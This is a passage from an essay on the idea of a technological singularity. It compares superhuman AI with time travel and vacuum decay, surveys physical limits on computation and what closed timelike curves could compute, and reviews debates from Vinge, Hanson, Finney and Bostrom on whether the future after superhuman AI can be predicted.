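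Michael Nielsen questioned the other half of the argument on the mailing list. He asked whether a superintelligence might find ways around the resistance, and why interruptions should be more than temporary. Vinge thought some apparently immovable barriers might turn out to be misconceptions. Both points are fair if the barriers are power cuts and hostile neighbours. Neither applies to the speed of light unless current physics is wrong, and on the physics view, a true singularity would require discovering that it is.

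### How far away the limits are

Szabo argued that every growth curve that looks exponential or faster must eventually flatten, because the number of particles people can reach limits how much information they can process. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a steady speed fills a sphere, whose volume grows with the cube of its radius. Between the thousandth and two-thousandth years of expansion, the volume would increase eightfold, which is three doublings. Computing power that doubled every two years would double five hundred times in the same period. Szabo allowed one exception, the discovery of currently unknown physics.

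A commenter under Szabo's post answered that the limits were so high they might as well be infinite, and pointed to calculations by the physicist Seth Lloyd. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. The maximum rate is 2E/(πħ) changes a second, where E is the energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it can perform at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To get near this rate, a computer would have to turn all its mass into energy, under conditions like those in a nuclear explosion.

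Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, later used the same figure to argue with someone who thought that the energy needs of computers ruled out a rapid intelligence explosion. For a computer with the mass of the Earth, it gives a limit of about 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations a second. The fastest computers Gwern had in mind managed about 10¹⁸, which is 57 orders of magnitude lower. He asked what a machine could do with that much computing power that it couldn't do with a ten-billionth of it, and how anyone would know. He had first given the total as 3 × 10⁶⁵, which is ten billion times too small. He then admitted the error in a footnote and asked whether the reader had noticed.

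Gwern's opponent replied that ordinary computers face a much stricter limit. Each time a conventional chip erases one bit, it must give off a minimum amount of heat, which at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This is a better objection, but the limit still allows a great deal of computation. The world generates electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 trillion watts, enough to erase roughly 10³³ bits a second. Even if every arithmetic operation required ten thousand erasures, that would allow about 10²⁹ operations a second, a hundred billion times what Gwern's example machine could do. Real chips use far more energy than the minimum, and engineers may never get close to it.

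Limits much nearer than these could still matter. A *Summary* of philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* gives bottlenecks as one reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, since a process can run no faster than its slowest part. If AI makes 95 percent of the work of improving AI arbitrarily fast but the other 5 percent takes as long as before, the whole process becomes at most twenty times as fast. Building a chip factory might well be part of that 5 percent. This rules out a literal infinity while the bottleneck lasts, but a twentyfold speedup would still be a very big event.

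Szabo and Gwern are both right about the question each was mainly asking. Growth that obeys known physics is finite, so Gwern's numbers don't support a literal singularity. But they do weaken the inference that finite growth wouldn't be very important. If progress slows only after computers have become a billion times as powerful, the eventual slowdown won't reassure people who live through the rapid growth before it.

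The physicist Frank Tipler proposed a route to a true infinity. He argued that the inhabitants of a collapsing universe could use the energy of the collapse to think faster and faster, fitting infinitely many thoughts into the finite time before the end. This would be a singularity in every sense discussed so far, because the infinity of thought would coincide with a gravitational singularity. But the proposal needs a universe that collapses, and astronomers have found that the expansion of ours is speeding up.

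### Rewriting the laws of physics

The physics view also has an argument from scale, which doesn't depend on infinity. In the 1998 discussion, Damien Broderick listed three meanings of "singularity" that Anders Sandberg had collected. In the Transcension, people become something completely different and unknowable by augmenting themselves or copying their minds into computers. The Inflexion Point is when the S-shaped curve of progress begins to level off. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which the world becomes too strange to predict or understand.

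Broderick noted that the Wall can look like the Transcension, but only because of our ignorance. A limit on prediction implies nothing about what lies beyond it. The Transcension may go much further and include engineering spacetime, creating new universes and the "wholesale re-writing of the laws of physics". Mitchell Porter, another commenter, called this last possibility "the Vastening".

The Vastening would be a far larger change than superhuman AI because it would alter what the laws of physics permit. A more intelligent mind can find possibilities that humans miss, but those laws determine which possibilities exist. Sullivan used a picture from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that shows all truths as a square, and the truths that a formal system can prove as a branching tree inside it. Sullivan supposed that the tree is everything humans have learned, and that a newborn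 superhuman mind finds every branch obvious. The mind can grow new branches much more quickly than people can, but it is still inside the square. Sullivan used this to argue that humans could follow such a mind, given enough time. The picture also illustrates the physics view if the square stands for everything the laws of nature permit, because superhuman AI would fill in more of the square without changing its edges.

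Broderick didn't reserve the word "singularity" for the Vastening. He thought almost all the lessons of human history might no longer apply after the middle of the twenty-first century, and named game theory and "the remote laws of physics" as possible exceptions. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of the three meanings because it is so overwhelming that people stop asking questions about it.

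Predictions that physics will disappear can also be consistent with unchanged physical laws. In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky predicted that "our bodies, our stupidity, our physics, and our society will evaporate". His example was a basketball in flight. He described its particles as a vast quantum computer that performs one simple sum, and said a superintelligence would put the same matter to better use. Basketballs and much of the familiar behaviour of large objects would disappear because the matter had been rearranged, but its particles would follow the same laws as before.

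On the physics view, superhuman AI might cause a singularity without being one. Szabo's exception for unknown physics allows for this, and a superhuman physicist would be a good candidate to discover any such physics. Vinge said that Greg Egan's science fiction about quantum mechanics had made his own kind of optimism seem "homey and conservative."

The weakest part of the physics view is the phrase "a break in physical law". If it refers to the laws as physicists currently state them, such breaks have already happened. Nineteenth-century chemists believed that one element could never turn into another, until the study of radioactivity showed that some do so by themselves. This revolutionized physics, but nobody calls it a singularity. If the phrase refers to the real laws of nature, nothing can break them, because any violation would show that the supposed law was not a real one.

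A defender of the physics view can avoid both problems by specifying how basic the rule has to be. Chemists gave up the permanence of the elements and kept nearly everything else they knew. Other rules support almost all our reasoning about the world. The best example is that causes come before their effects. Experiments depend on this rule, since a scientist changes one thing and then looks for what follows. Memories, contracts and plans depend on it too.

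A machine that could visit any past date is therefore a better test case than a faster spaceship or a new source of energy. On the physics view, it would count as a singularity simply because it appears to break a physical law, although general relativity may permit some paths into the past.

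## What unlimited time travel would change

People who say that an invention would "change the laws of physics" can mean three different things. They may mean that the laws themselves would change, for example that gravity would become weaker. They may mean that physicists would find a mistake in their theory, as they did when Einstein's account of motion replaced Newton's, although the planets kept moving as they always had. Or they may only mean that somebody would use a possibility the laws had always contained. The first laser, built in 1960, changed no law. It used an effect implied by Einstein's work of 1917, in which light triggers the release of more light.

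If general relativity already permits paths into the past, building a time machine might only use the existing laws of physics, as building the first laser did, rather than change them.

### Paths into the past

Nothing can outrun light, so an event can affect only the places and times that a traveller or signal could reach from it. These make up the event's future light cone. Without gravity, the cones of all events point the same way. In a letter to the science review Inference (2018), the astrophysicist Jean-Pierre Luminet compared them to upright ears of wheat in a field. Gravity tilts the cones. If it tilts them far enough along some route, a traveller can stay inside the cone at every step, never exceed the speed of light, and still return to the event she started from, with her watch running forwards all the way. Physicists call such a route a closed timelike curve.

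The logician Kurt Gödel found the best-known example in 1949. He solved Einstein's equations for a universe that rotates as a whole, and every event in it lies on a closed timelike curve. The traveller would have to accelerate, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel and Modern Physics*, the calculated fuel requirement should discourage anyone from trying. Unlike ours, Gödel's universe doesn't expand, and astronomers have found no sign that ours rotates nearly fast enough. In 1974 Frank Tipler, who later proposed the infinite computation in a collapsing universe, found similar curves around a rapidly spinning cylinder, but his cylinder was infinitely long.

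Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever suggested in 1988 that a civilisation might travel back in time using a wormhole, a short tunnel between two distant places. Suppose the builders leave one mouth of the tunnel on Earth in the year 2100 and send the other away on a spaceship at nearly the speed of light. Moving clocks run slow, so the ship could return in the year 12,100 with its own clock showing that only two weeks have passed. Inside the tunnel, the two mouths have stayed next to each other and their clocks still agree. Someone who enters the returned mouth in 12,100 therefore comes out of the Earth mouth in 2100, two weeks after the ship left.

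The earliest time this wormhole could reach is when the two clocks began to differ, so nobody could use it to reach 2099. It would therefore not provide the unlimited time travel described by the physics view. Travel to any past date would require something closer to Gödel's universe.

The wormhole would also collapse unless something with negative energy held it open. No ordinary matter has negative energy, but quantum theory allows small amounts of it. For example, two conducting plates very close together lower the energy of the space between them below that of ordinary empty space. In *Time Travel and Computing*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) suggested that holding a wormhole open this way would take roughly a planet's worth of aluminium, spread into plates as large as the area inside the Earth's orbit and held an atom's width apart.

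A more recent model needs neither negative energy nor matter of any kind. In *A Simple Minkowskian Time-Travel Spacetime* (2024), the philosopher of physics John Norton cut the flat spacetime of special relativity in two along a line in time and discarded one half. He then folded the cut edge of the other half around one instant and joined it to itself. The point on the edge one hour after that instant became the same event as the point one hour before it, and likewise for every other interval. In the resulting spacetime, a spaceship drifting with its engines off eventually comes within signalling range of its earlier self.

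The two versions of the traveller age in opposite directions, like Merlyn and Arthur in T. H. White's *The Sword in the Stone*, so the path isn't a closed timelike curve in the standard sense. The fold also leaves a singularity at its centre, but Einstein's equations hold everywhere else. Norton offered the model as a teaching example, and nobody knows how to fold a real spacetime. Still, it shows that general relativity places few constraints on a universe with time travel.

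### Visiting the past and rewriting it

The best-known objection to time travel is the grandfather paradox. If a traveller killed her grandfather in his youth, she would never have been born, so she could not have killed him. According to the self-consistency principle, which the physicist Igor Novikov championed, only histories without contradictions can occur. The traveller can visit her grandfather, but her gun jams or she shoots the wrong man, because the past already includes her visit.

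The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the principle with a camera. The camera photographs an object that comes out of a time machine, and the object is the developed negative of that same photograph. Since a negative turns black into white and white into black, it seems that no picture could be its own negative. But a uniformly grey one could. If x is the brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, developing the film turns x into 1 − x. A consistent history needs

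x = 1 − x

and therefore x = ½. A mathematical theorem guarantees some such solution whenever small changes in the brightness of the object produce only small changes in the film.

The guarantee does not cover every case. Suppose a pointer can take any value greater than 0 and less than 1, and a machine always sets it to half the value that arrives from the future. No consistent value exists, because only 0 is half of itself and the pointer cannot be at 0.

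In 1991 Fernando Echeverria, Gunnar Klinkhammer and Thorne studied a more realistic case, in which a billiard ball enters a wormhole, comes out earlier and could knock its earlier self off course. They found that the ball could instead strike its earlier self a glancing blow, sending it into the wormhole at exactly the angle that produced the blow. They found no starting path without a consistent outcome, although their search wasn't complete. Many starting paths had several consistent outcomes, and the laws gave no reason to expect one rather than another.

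In all these solutions, the film and the billiard balls obey the ordinary laws at every moment. If general relativity is right about the loops, the laws already allow consistent time travel.

Most time-travel stories involve more than this, because their heroes go back and change the past. In ordinary time, 1990 happens only once, so it can't be one way at first and another way afterwards. Changing it would require a second kind of time, in which one whole history replaces another.

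Yudkowsky (2012), in *Causal Universes*, pointed out that a computer could easily simulate a world with unlimited time travel. It would save a copy of the world every nanosecond. When somebody used the time machine at nine o'clock to go back to eight, the computer would load the copy from eight o'clock, add the traveller, and continue from there. The computer's own running time, outside the simulated world, would serve as a second time dimension. General relativity has nothing that could serve as one.

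A machine that rewrote the past would therefore show that physicists had overlooked a second dimension of time. That would be a much bigger mistake in the theory than Newton's, but the laws themselves would not have changed, because the second dimension would have existed before anybody used it.

With consistent time travel, a computer could no longer work out a universe's history from start to finish. In the same essay, Yudkowsky considered a toy universe of 16 cells, each alive or dead, that lasts for three ticks of a clock. He let one cell's state on the second tick depend on its state on the third, so a computer would need the third tick before it could calculate the second. It can still list all 2⁴⁸ possible histories, about 281 trillion, and discard those that break the rules. More than one may remain, and no chain of causes explains why one of them should happen instead of another.

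The toy universe keeps all its laws but loses the order in which causes produce effects. That order is not one of the equations of physics, so a time machine could upset it without breaking any of them. Defenders of the physics view therefore have a better argument if they claim that time travel upsets cause and effect, rather than that it breaks the equations.

The growth of disorder causes a separate problem. Anything that goes all the way round an exact loop must end in the state it started in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Carlo Rovelli has argued that not even a clock could do this, because a clock needs friction to count its ticks, and friction increases disorder. Neither could a person who forms memories. A traveller who only comes near her earlier self avoids this argument but may still face a related one. As Norton recounts, Einstein objected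 to Gödel that sending signals into the past would conflict with the steady growth of disorder.

### Whether physics prevents time machines

A solution of Einstein's equations may contain closed timelike curves, which are loops through time, without showing how they could be created. In 1992 Stephen Hawking proposed the chronology protection conjecture, which holds that some physical mechanism always stops these loops from forming. The most likely mechanism is feedback, like the howl when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. Small quantum fluctuations, which exist even in empty space, could circulate near the boundary where loops first become possible and add to themselves until their energy grew without limit. Gravity from that energy might then destroy the loop before anybody could use it.

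Nobody has proved the conjecture. Hawking did prove that building a time machine within a finite region of an otherwise ordinary universe requires negative energy. But Xavier (2026), in *Closed Timelike Curves from a Vacuum Traveling Wave*, found a solution that the theorem doesn't cover, because the boundary of the region with time loops extends beyond any finite region.

In Xavier's solution, one direction closes on itself, so anyone who goes far enough along it returns to the start. The kind of circle this forms depends on h, which describes a passing wave, and f, which describes the curvature of the space around it. While h is greater than f, the circle is an ordinary loop in space, like the equator. When h falls below f, it becomes a closed timelike curve. The starting conditions contain no negative energy.

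This is some way from a building plan, because Xavier did not identify a source for the wave or work out how the region would join ordinary space outside it, and nobody knows whether the loop would be stable. *A no-go theorem for closed timelike curves in globally null-foliated spacetimes* (2026), a second preprint, raises a more general doubt. It traces the loops in several earlier models to a single step in their construction. Physicists took a coordinate that labels successive wavefronts of light and specified that the labels repeat after a certain distance. This step produced the loops, rather than anything gravity did afterwards. Xavier's model also uses a repeating coordinate, so the doubt appears to apply to it as well. If it does, a civilisation would need a way to make spacetime join up with itself, in addition to moving matter around.

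Luminet pointed out in his letter that the paths of travellers and light rays end at a gravitational singularity, and a path that ends cannot close into a loop. Roger Penrose and Hawking had shown in the 1960s that such singularities are unavoidable under a few plausible assumptions. Luminet argued that every known route into the past violates at least one of these assumptions, since wormholes need negative energy, the spinning cylinders are infinitely long, and the real universe doesn't rotate like Gödel's. If he is right, the conditions that produce gravitational singularities also prevent time travel. He thought journeys to the past "seem absolutely impossible" on current knowledge, but allowed that future physics might hold surprises.

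A working time machine would not change the laws of physics. If the laws allow loops in time, the machine would use a possibility that already existed. If physicists had accepted chronology protection by then, the machine would prove them wrong about what the laws allow.

### A change in the constants of nature

Vacuum decay is much closer to what most people imagine when they hear that physics would change. Fields fill even empty space, and some of the constants listed in textbooks depend on the values of these fields. The Higgs field, for example, determines the mass of the electron. Physicists call such numbers effective constants because they would change if the fields settled into a different state.

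Our vacuum may not be the state with the lowest energy. If it isn't, it is like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill, with a small chance under quantum theory of escaping through the side. A tiny bubble of the new vacuum would then appear somewhere and expand at almost the speed of light, so no warning could arrive much before it. Particles inside the bubble could have different masses, and chemistry as we know it would be impossible. In 1980, Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated how gravity would affect this process. They found that if the new vacuum had negative energy, the space inside the bubble would soon collapse under its own gravity and end in a gravitational singularity.

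Even vacuum decay would not change the deepest equations, since the same equations apply on both sides of the bubble's wall. But it would change nearly everything scientists have measured, whereas a closed timelike curve would not change the mass of the electron or the rest of chemistry. If the physics view is about physics changing, its main example should be vacuum decay, not the time machine. Vacuum decay could happen without anyone inventing anything, though the usual estimates put the expected wait at far longer than the present age of the universe.

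### What a time loop can compute

Unlike vacuum decay or superhuman AI, the time machine might solve problems that no ordinary computer can solve. Computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which ones.

Time travel wouldn't remove the limits on computing time simply by letting a computer run for as long as necessary and send the answer back to the moment before it started. *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) gives two reasons. The user might receive the answer and then change the question, which is the grandfather paradox again. And getting the result early doesn't reduce the work in a calculation that takes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years, so a fair comparison has to count all the work done inside the loop.

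Moravec's 1991 design needs very little computation. He imagined a circuit component with a negative time delay, whose output now is whatever its input will receive a moment later. With such a component, a machine can send a number back to itself. Suppose it must find a divisor of 15 other than 1 and 15. It receives a number from the future and divides 15 by it once. If the number divides 15 exactly, the machine sends the same number back. If not, it sends the next number, returning to 2 after the end of the list. The table shows what the machine would send for some of the numbers it might receive, both for 15 and for 13.

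| Number that arrives | Number sent back, testing 15 | Number sent back, testing 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 12 | 13 | 2 |

A history is consistent only if the number that arrives matches the number the machine sends back. When the machine tests 15, only 3 and 5 match. One of them arrives, and the machine checks it with a single division and sends it back. Moravec used the same method to find a route through a list of cities shorter than a chosen limit, a problem that becomes extremely hard for ordinary computers as the list grows.

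With unlimited time travel, an answer could exist without anyone having searched for it. *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, 2016) compares this to a time traveller who dictates Shakespeare's plays to Shakespeare. Shakespeare writes them down, later generations preserve them, and the traveller learns them from a book. The story contains no contradiction, even though nobody composes the plays.

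If the machine is given 13, which is prime, every number from 2 to 12 leads to a different number, so no history is consistent. Moravec expected that in such cases the circuit would fail to start or stay in an undecided state.

The physicist David Deutsch proposed a more exact answer in 1991. He required the probabilities, rather than any single number, to be consistent. In the grandfather paradox, let p be the probability that the traveller is born. If she is born, she prevents her own birth, so p must equal 1 − p, which gives p = ½. For the machine testing 13, all of each number's probability moves to the next number round the circle. The probabilities match before and after only if all eleven numbers are equally likely, each with probability 1/11.

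A user would then receive a random number between 2 and 12, perhaps 7, which doesn't divide 13. This one wrong answer is enough to show that no right answer exists, because if 13 had a divisor in that range, all the probability would end up on divisors. With 15, for example, any probability on 4 moves to 5 and never leaves.

Aaronson and Watrous proved that a machine with a loop of reasonable size can quickly solve exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. An ordinary computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. "Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. One problem in this class is deciding whether White can force a win at Go within n² moves on a board of n by n points.

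Their construction, which they credit to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, spreads a very long calculation over many possible histories. The machine receives a snapshot of one stage of the calculation and a bit that stands for the final answer. It performs one step of the calculation and sends the new snapshot back in time with the same bit. If the snapshot shows a finished calculation, the machine instead sets the bit to the result and sends back the starting position. A wrong bit can't survive, because the final step would correct it and nothing would change it back. The only consistent arrangement makes every stage of the calculation equally likely, always with the correct bit. The user can therefore ignore the snapshot and read the answer from the bit, although the machine has performed only one step.

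Aaronson and Watrous also showed that a quantum computer with a time loop is no more powerful than an ordinary computer with one. Both can solve PSPACE problems and nothing harder.

A superhuman AI could in principle also solve all these problems, because an ordinary computer can solve them given enough memory and time. Large problems would probably take longer than the stars will last. Nearly all experts believe that PSPACE problems are slow to solve on ordinary computers, but nobody has proved it. If a fast method exists, a superhuman AI might discover it, and then time loops of a reasonable size would offer nothing new.

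### A problem that no program can solve

Aaronson and colleagues showed that a time loop of unlimited size could solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Moravec did not go as far as unlimited loops, and left infinite problems like this one "hopelessly out of reach".

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist.

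The time-loop machine receives a supposed record of the first steps of the program in question. It then follows three rules:

- If the record is correct and shows the program stopping, the machine sends it back unchanged.
- If the record is correct but the program hasn't stopped yet, the machine tosses a coin. On heads it adds one more step to the record, and on tails it returns to a record with no steps.
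- If the record contains a mistake, the machine returns to the record with no steps.

If the program stops after three steps, three heads in a row turn the empty record into the complete one, which never changes again. All the probability collects on the complete record, and the user receives proof that the program stops. If the program runs forever, no record is final, and the consistent probabilities are ½ for a record of no steps, ¼ for one step, ⅛ for two steps, and so on. The user receives a record of an unfinished program, one step long on average, and can conclude that the program will never stop.

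Such a machine could settle many open questions in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It is easy to write a program that tests these numbers in turn and stops if it finds an exception. Anyone who knew whether the program ever stops would know whether the conjecture is true.

No AI on ordinary hardware could match the machine, because the AI is itself a program and Turing's proof covers all programs. Greater speed, better training and more memory wouldn't change that. Neither would self-improvement, because an AI that rewrites itself a thousand times is still carrying out one long computation that follows from its original instructions and the data it receives. Random numbers and quantum computers don't help either. The AI could decide many cases correctly, far more than any human could, but there would always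 be programs that it got wrong or never decided.

This is the only precise sense so far in which unlimited time travel would beat every possible superhuman AI, and it depends heavily on the time travel being unlimited. If a program stops only after a trillion steps, the record sent around the loop must cover all trillion steps. No one can say in advance how long a record will be needed, so the loop must be able to carry messages of any length. Aaronson and colleagues noted that limiting the length would reduce the machine's power to PSPACE. A real loop in a universe with finite energy would presumably have such a limit.

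Deutsch's model may also be wrong. Seth Lloyd and his collaborators proposed another in 2011, which keeps only the runs in which the message ends as it began. Aaronson and colleagues found that in this model, even a loop of unlimited size solves no problems that ordinary computers can't, unless we also assume, rather generously, that runs that never finish can be ignored. History might also stay consistent without any problem being solved, for example if the computer breaks down before anyone switches it on.

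Some people will take the halting result as evidence that closed timelike curves can't exist. Aaronson and colleagues wrote that they had no objection to this inference, which is reasonable but not a proof.

The practical advantage of time travel over intelligence is smaller than the theory suggests. Moravec's example of an infinite problem was Fermat's last theorem, which he thought might well be true but impossible to prove. His machine could have looked for counterexamples only among numbers small enough to fit in its circuits. Three years later the mathematician Andrew Wiles completed a proof using ordinary human intelligence. Even a perfect search through finitely many numbers could not have proved the theorem.

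### Whether superhuman AI could build a time machine

A superhuman AI might invent the time machine, in which case the singularity would be the same event, or at least the same chain of events, on both the capability view and the physics view. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had this idea in the 1980s and developed it in the blog post *Time Travel, Free Will, Ouspensky, Xaj Kalikak, and The Trans-temporal Post-Singularity Ubermind* (Goertzel, 2005). He imagined that the invention would begin an age in which travellers move freely through time. The history of the universe would have two parts, one in which influences run only forwards in time and a later one in which they run both ways.

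Goertzel suggested that travellers could go back freely only as far as the invention of the time machine, because we see no obvious signs of visitors before then. He relied on a calculation by the physicists Daniel Greenberger and Karl Svozil, in which quantum waves that travel into the past cancel every alternative that conflicts with what has already happened. Goertzel called his idea "whacky speculation", but added that known physics didn't make it impossible.

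The natural reply is Gregory Benford's remark that superhuman minds would still have to obey the laws of the universe. If chronology protection is one of those laws, no engineer, however clever, could build a time machine.

The reply is correct, but nobody knows yet whether it applies to time machines. Most physicists who work on the question expect that settling it will require a quantum theory of gravity, and nobody has a complete one. A superhuman AI might find that theory long before human physicists would. The theory might show that time loops are impossible, that they require a star's mass of exotic matter, or that they are easier to make than anyone had supposed. But the AI might need experiments to choose between rival theories, and those experiments could require energies that no laboratory can reach.

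Goertzel described his age of time travel as a vision of the "post-Singularity" world, so he placed the singularity before the AI built its time machine. Someone who holds the physics view would place it at the first trip into the past, perhaps centuries after the AI arrived. If the laws of physics rule out such trips, then on that view the singularity would never happen, however intelligent the machines became.

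## What could still be predicted after each event

People who debate whether superhuman AI or time travel better deserves the word "singularity" tend to appeal to the same property, that nobody can predict what comes after it. The philosopher Max More and the inventor Ray Kurzweil list three definitions of the singularity, the first of which is a "wall" beyond which "we can no longer say anything useful about the future" (*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*).

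A useful prediction doesn't have to be certain. In his comment for the 1998 discussion, Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and called the future predictable wherever people have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. By this standard, it is an extreme claim that there is a wall across the future, because it means nobody has grounds for thinking any outcome beyond some date more likely than another.

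### As goldfish are to us

Vinge's argument that we can't see beyond the singularity rests on a comparison with animals. In a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he was probably more convinced of this than most people, and that a goldfish could not understand what he and Orban were doing that afternoon.

If superhuman minds exceed ours by as much as ours exceed a goldfish's, we may be unable to form the concepts we would need to follow them, however much information we had. A goldfish could watch interviews from its bowl every day for a year and still have no concept of a question. In his 1993 essay, Vinge gave some idea of what those concepts might involve. He imagined minds that copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self-awareness that grows or shrinks to suit the task. He thought that even good and evil might stop making sense, because our ideas of them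 assume separate, lasting minds that exchange information slowly.

Vinge noticed that the 1998 commenters attacked this part of his position more than any other. Most of his earlier audiences had doubted that machines could match humans at all.

Robin Hanson's main objection was that minds do not form a single ranking in which each level is incomprehensible to the one below. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and very restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought about anything. Humans crossed the line between restricted and general when they acquired language. Hanson pointed out that people had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work, although everyday experience had not prepared anyone for such machines.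 He expected people to understand the general nature of many minds more capable than their own, and thought that the view ahead "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he found it increasingly plausible to take a more level-headed view, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's. It would make decisions using the results of a vast amount of unconscious work, and would look from the outside like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. He was more confident of his mild claim that progress would become less knowable than before.

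Vinge's picture of a superhuman with good intuition would only partly reassure a forecaster. People recognise a friend's face at once but can't explain how. A superhuman might similarly say that a certain drug will work, but be unable to give reasons that any human, or even its own conscious part, could check.

Hanson's argument also shows less about prediction than about understanding, since a person who eventually grasps what a faster mind did last year does so too late to forecast it. *Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 message to the Extropians list, concedes this while defending the view that superhuman minds would be understandable. It describes an old computer chip trying to decrypt keys that a much newer chip generates and changes every day. The old chip eventually decrypts a key, but by then the key is obsolete.

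Hanson later told the list that Vinge had mostly satisfied him, since he could hardly object to "qualitatively less understandable". He thought the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that the world might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of technology, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Yudkowsky used the same concession for the opposite purpose in one of the posts by Sullivan, Broderick and Yudkowsky (1998). He argued that anyone who accepts an unknowable world in a billion years already accepts the singularity and is only choosing a comfortable speed for it. If minds can run much faster than ours, they could do a billion years' worth of thinking in less time.

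Both men treat the unknowable future as something that would come anyway, but sooner with superhuman AI. This makes the loss of foresight look like a difference of degree. Similarly, according to the July message, people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998.

### What insects know about people

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, questioned whether even the simplest animals understand as little as the goldfish argument requires. In the post that opens the selection by Finney and colleagues, he conceded that insects probably understand nothing in the human sense, but argued that evolution has given them a working model of a world that includes humans. A butterfly knows nothing about butterfly collecting, but it avoids large animals, including people with nets. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans successfully for thousands of years without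 knowing what a human is.

Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict some aspects of superhuman behaviour, in simple terms that matter to humans, and miss nearly all the rest. This considerably weakens the claim that the future can't be predicted once superhuman AI exists. If an ant can have a rough but useful model of people, humans, who can do physics, should be able to model a superhuman at least as well.

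However, Finney's examples are mostly of insects that survived. In the 1870s, swarms of Rocky Mountain locusts covered large parts of the American West. The species was last seen alive in 1902, probably because settlers, who weren't trying to exterminate it, had ploughed and irrigated the river valleys where it laid its eggs. The locusts would have coped with birds by instinct, but nothing in their past resembled a plough. A simple model of a more powerful creature works as long as that creature keeps doing the same kinds of things, but superhuman AI would matter most when it did something new.

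### Predicting results without predicting moves

Nick Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of a singularity. Taken seriously, that definition means we can't know anything about the world after a singularity. Nobody would then have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell which present actions would help.

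He predicted that a superintelligence would start to colonise space, and that its colonies would spread outwards as a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he thought people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also thought humans could influence the first superintelligence's values, since they would build it. Barring a serious mistake, it would keep those values and use its advanced technology to make the world fit them.

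Bostrom called this last idea the track hypothesis. Each value that powerful people might plausibly build into a machine leads to a different end state, in which matter is arranged to maximise that value. Once history is on one of these tracks, it stays there. To forecast the outcome, you would need to know the machine's values, but not what it would invent or in what order. His extreme example was a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn the universe into park benches. He thought the only implausible thing about such a mind was that somebody would choose to build it.

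The Arbital article *Vingean uncertainty* points out that anyone who could predict each move of the chess program Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted every move. But they knew how it chose its moves and that it was designed to win. A spectator at its 1997 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, could have bet sensibly on the result without being able to guess the next move.

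The forecast depends on knowing the system's goal, which was easy with Deep Blue because people had written it down. Modern AI systems acquire much of their behaviour in training, so their builders have to infer what the systems will pursue. Bostrom admitted that a mistake could produce unintended values, and that even a known value might not let us predict much. Someone might be certain that the universe will contain as much pleasure as possible and still not know what arrangement of matter achieves that, or what it would feel like.

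The strongest part of Bostrom's prediction about space is its limit on how fast a civilisation can expand. If a civilisation launches its first probes today, it can't affect anything more than a thousand light years away within a thousand years, however intelligent it becomes. The prediction that it will expand at nearly that rate is weaker, because it is a guess about motives. Mitchell Porter made fun of such guesses in the last of the posts by Sullivan and colleagues. He claimed to have discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and tossing a coin. His results were that superintelligences would be incomprehensible to humans and would not expand in all directions at just below the speed of light.

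### Futures that physics rules out

The ceiling on expansion is the kind of prediction that Nielsen defended at length. He doubted that superintelligent machines would necessarily take over everything humans care about, since the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and bacteria and people can both claim to dominate the Earth. In areas that the machines ignored, human life might remain as predictable or unpredictable as before. Even if they did take over, he thought, people could still rule out some futures because the machines would have to obey the laws of physics.

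His first example is signalling faster than light. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that anyone who could do this could also send messages into the past. Suppose a spaceship is ten light years from Earth and moving away at half the speed of light. Earth sends it a message that arrives immediately by Earth's clocks, and the ship sends a reply that arrives immediately by its own. The two sets of clocks disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. If v is the ship's speed, d its distance and c the speed of light, the reply reaches Earth earlier than the original message left by

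v × d / c²

which is five years in this case. Nobody has found any evidence of messages from the future, and there are other reasons for rejecting faster-than-light communication as well. Nielsen concluded that it is very probably impossible, even for a superintelligence.

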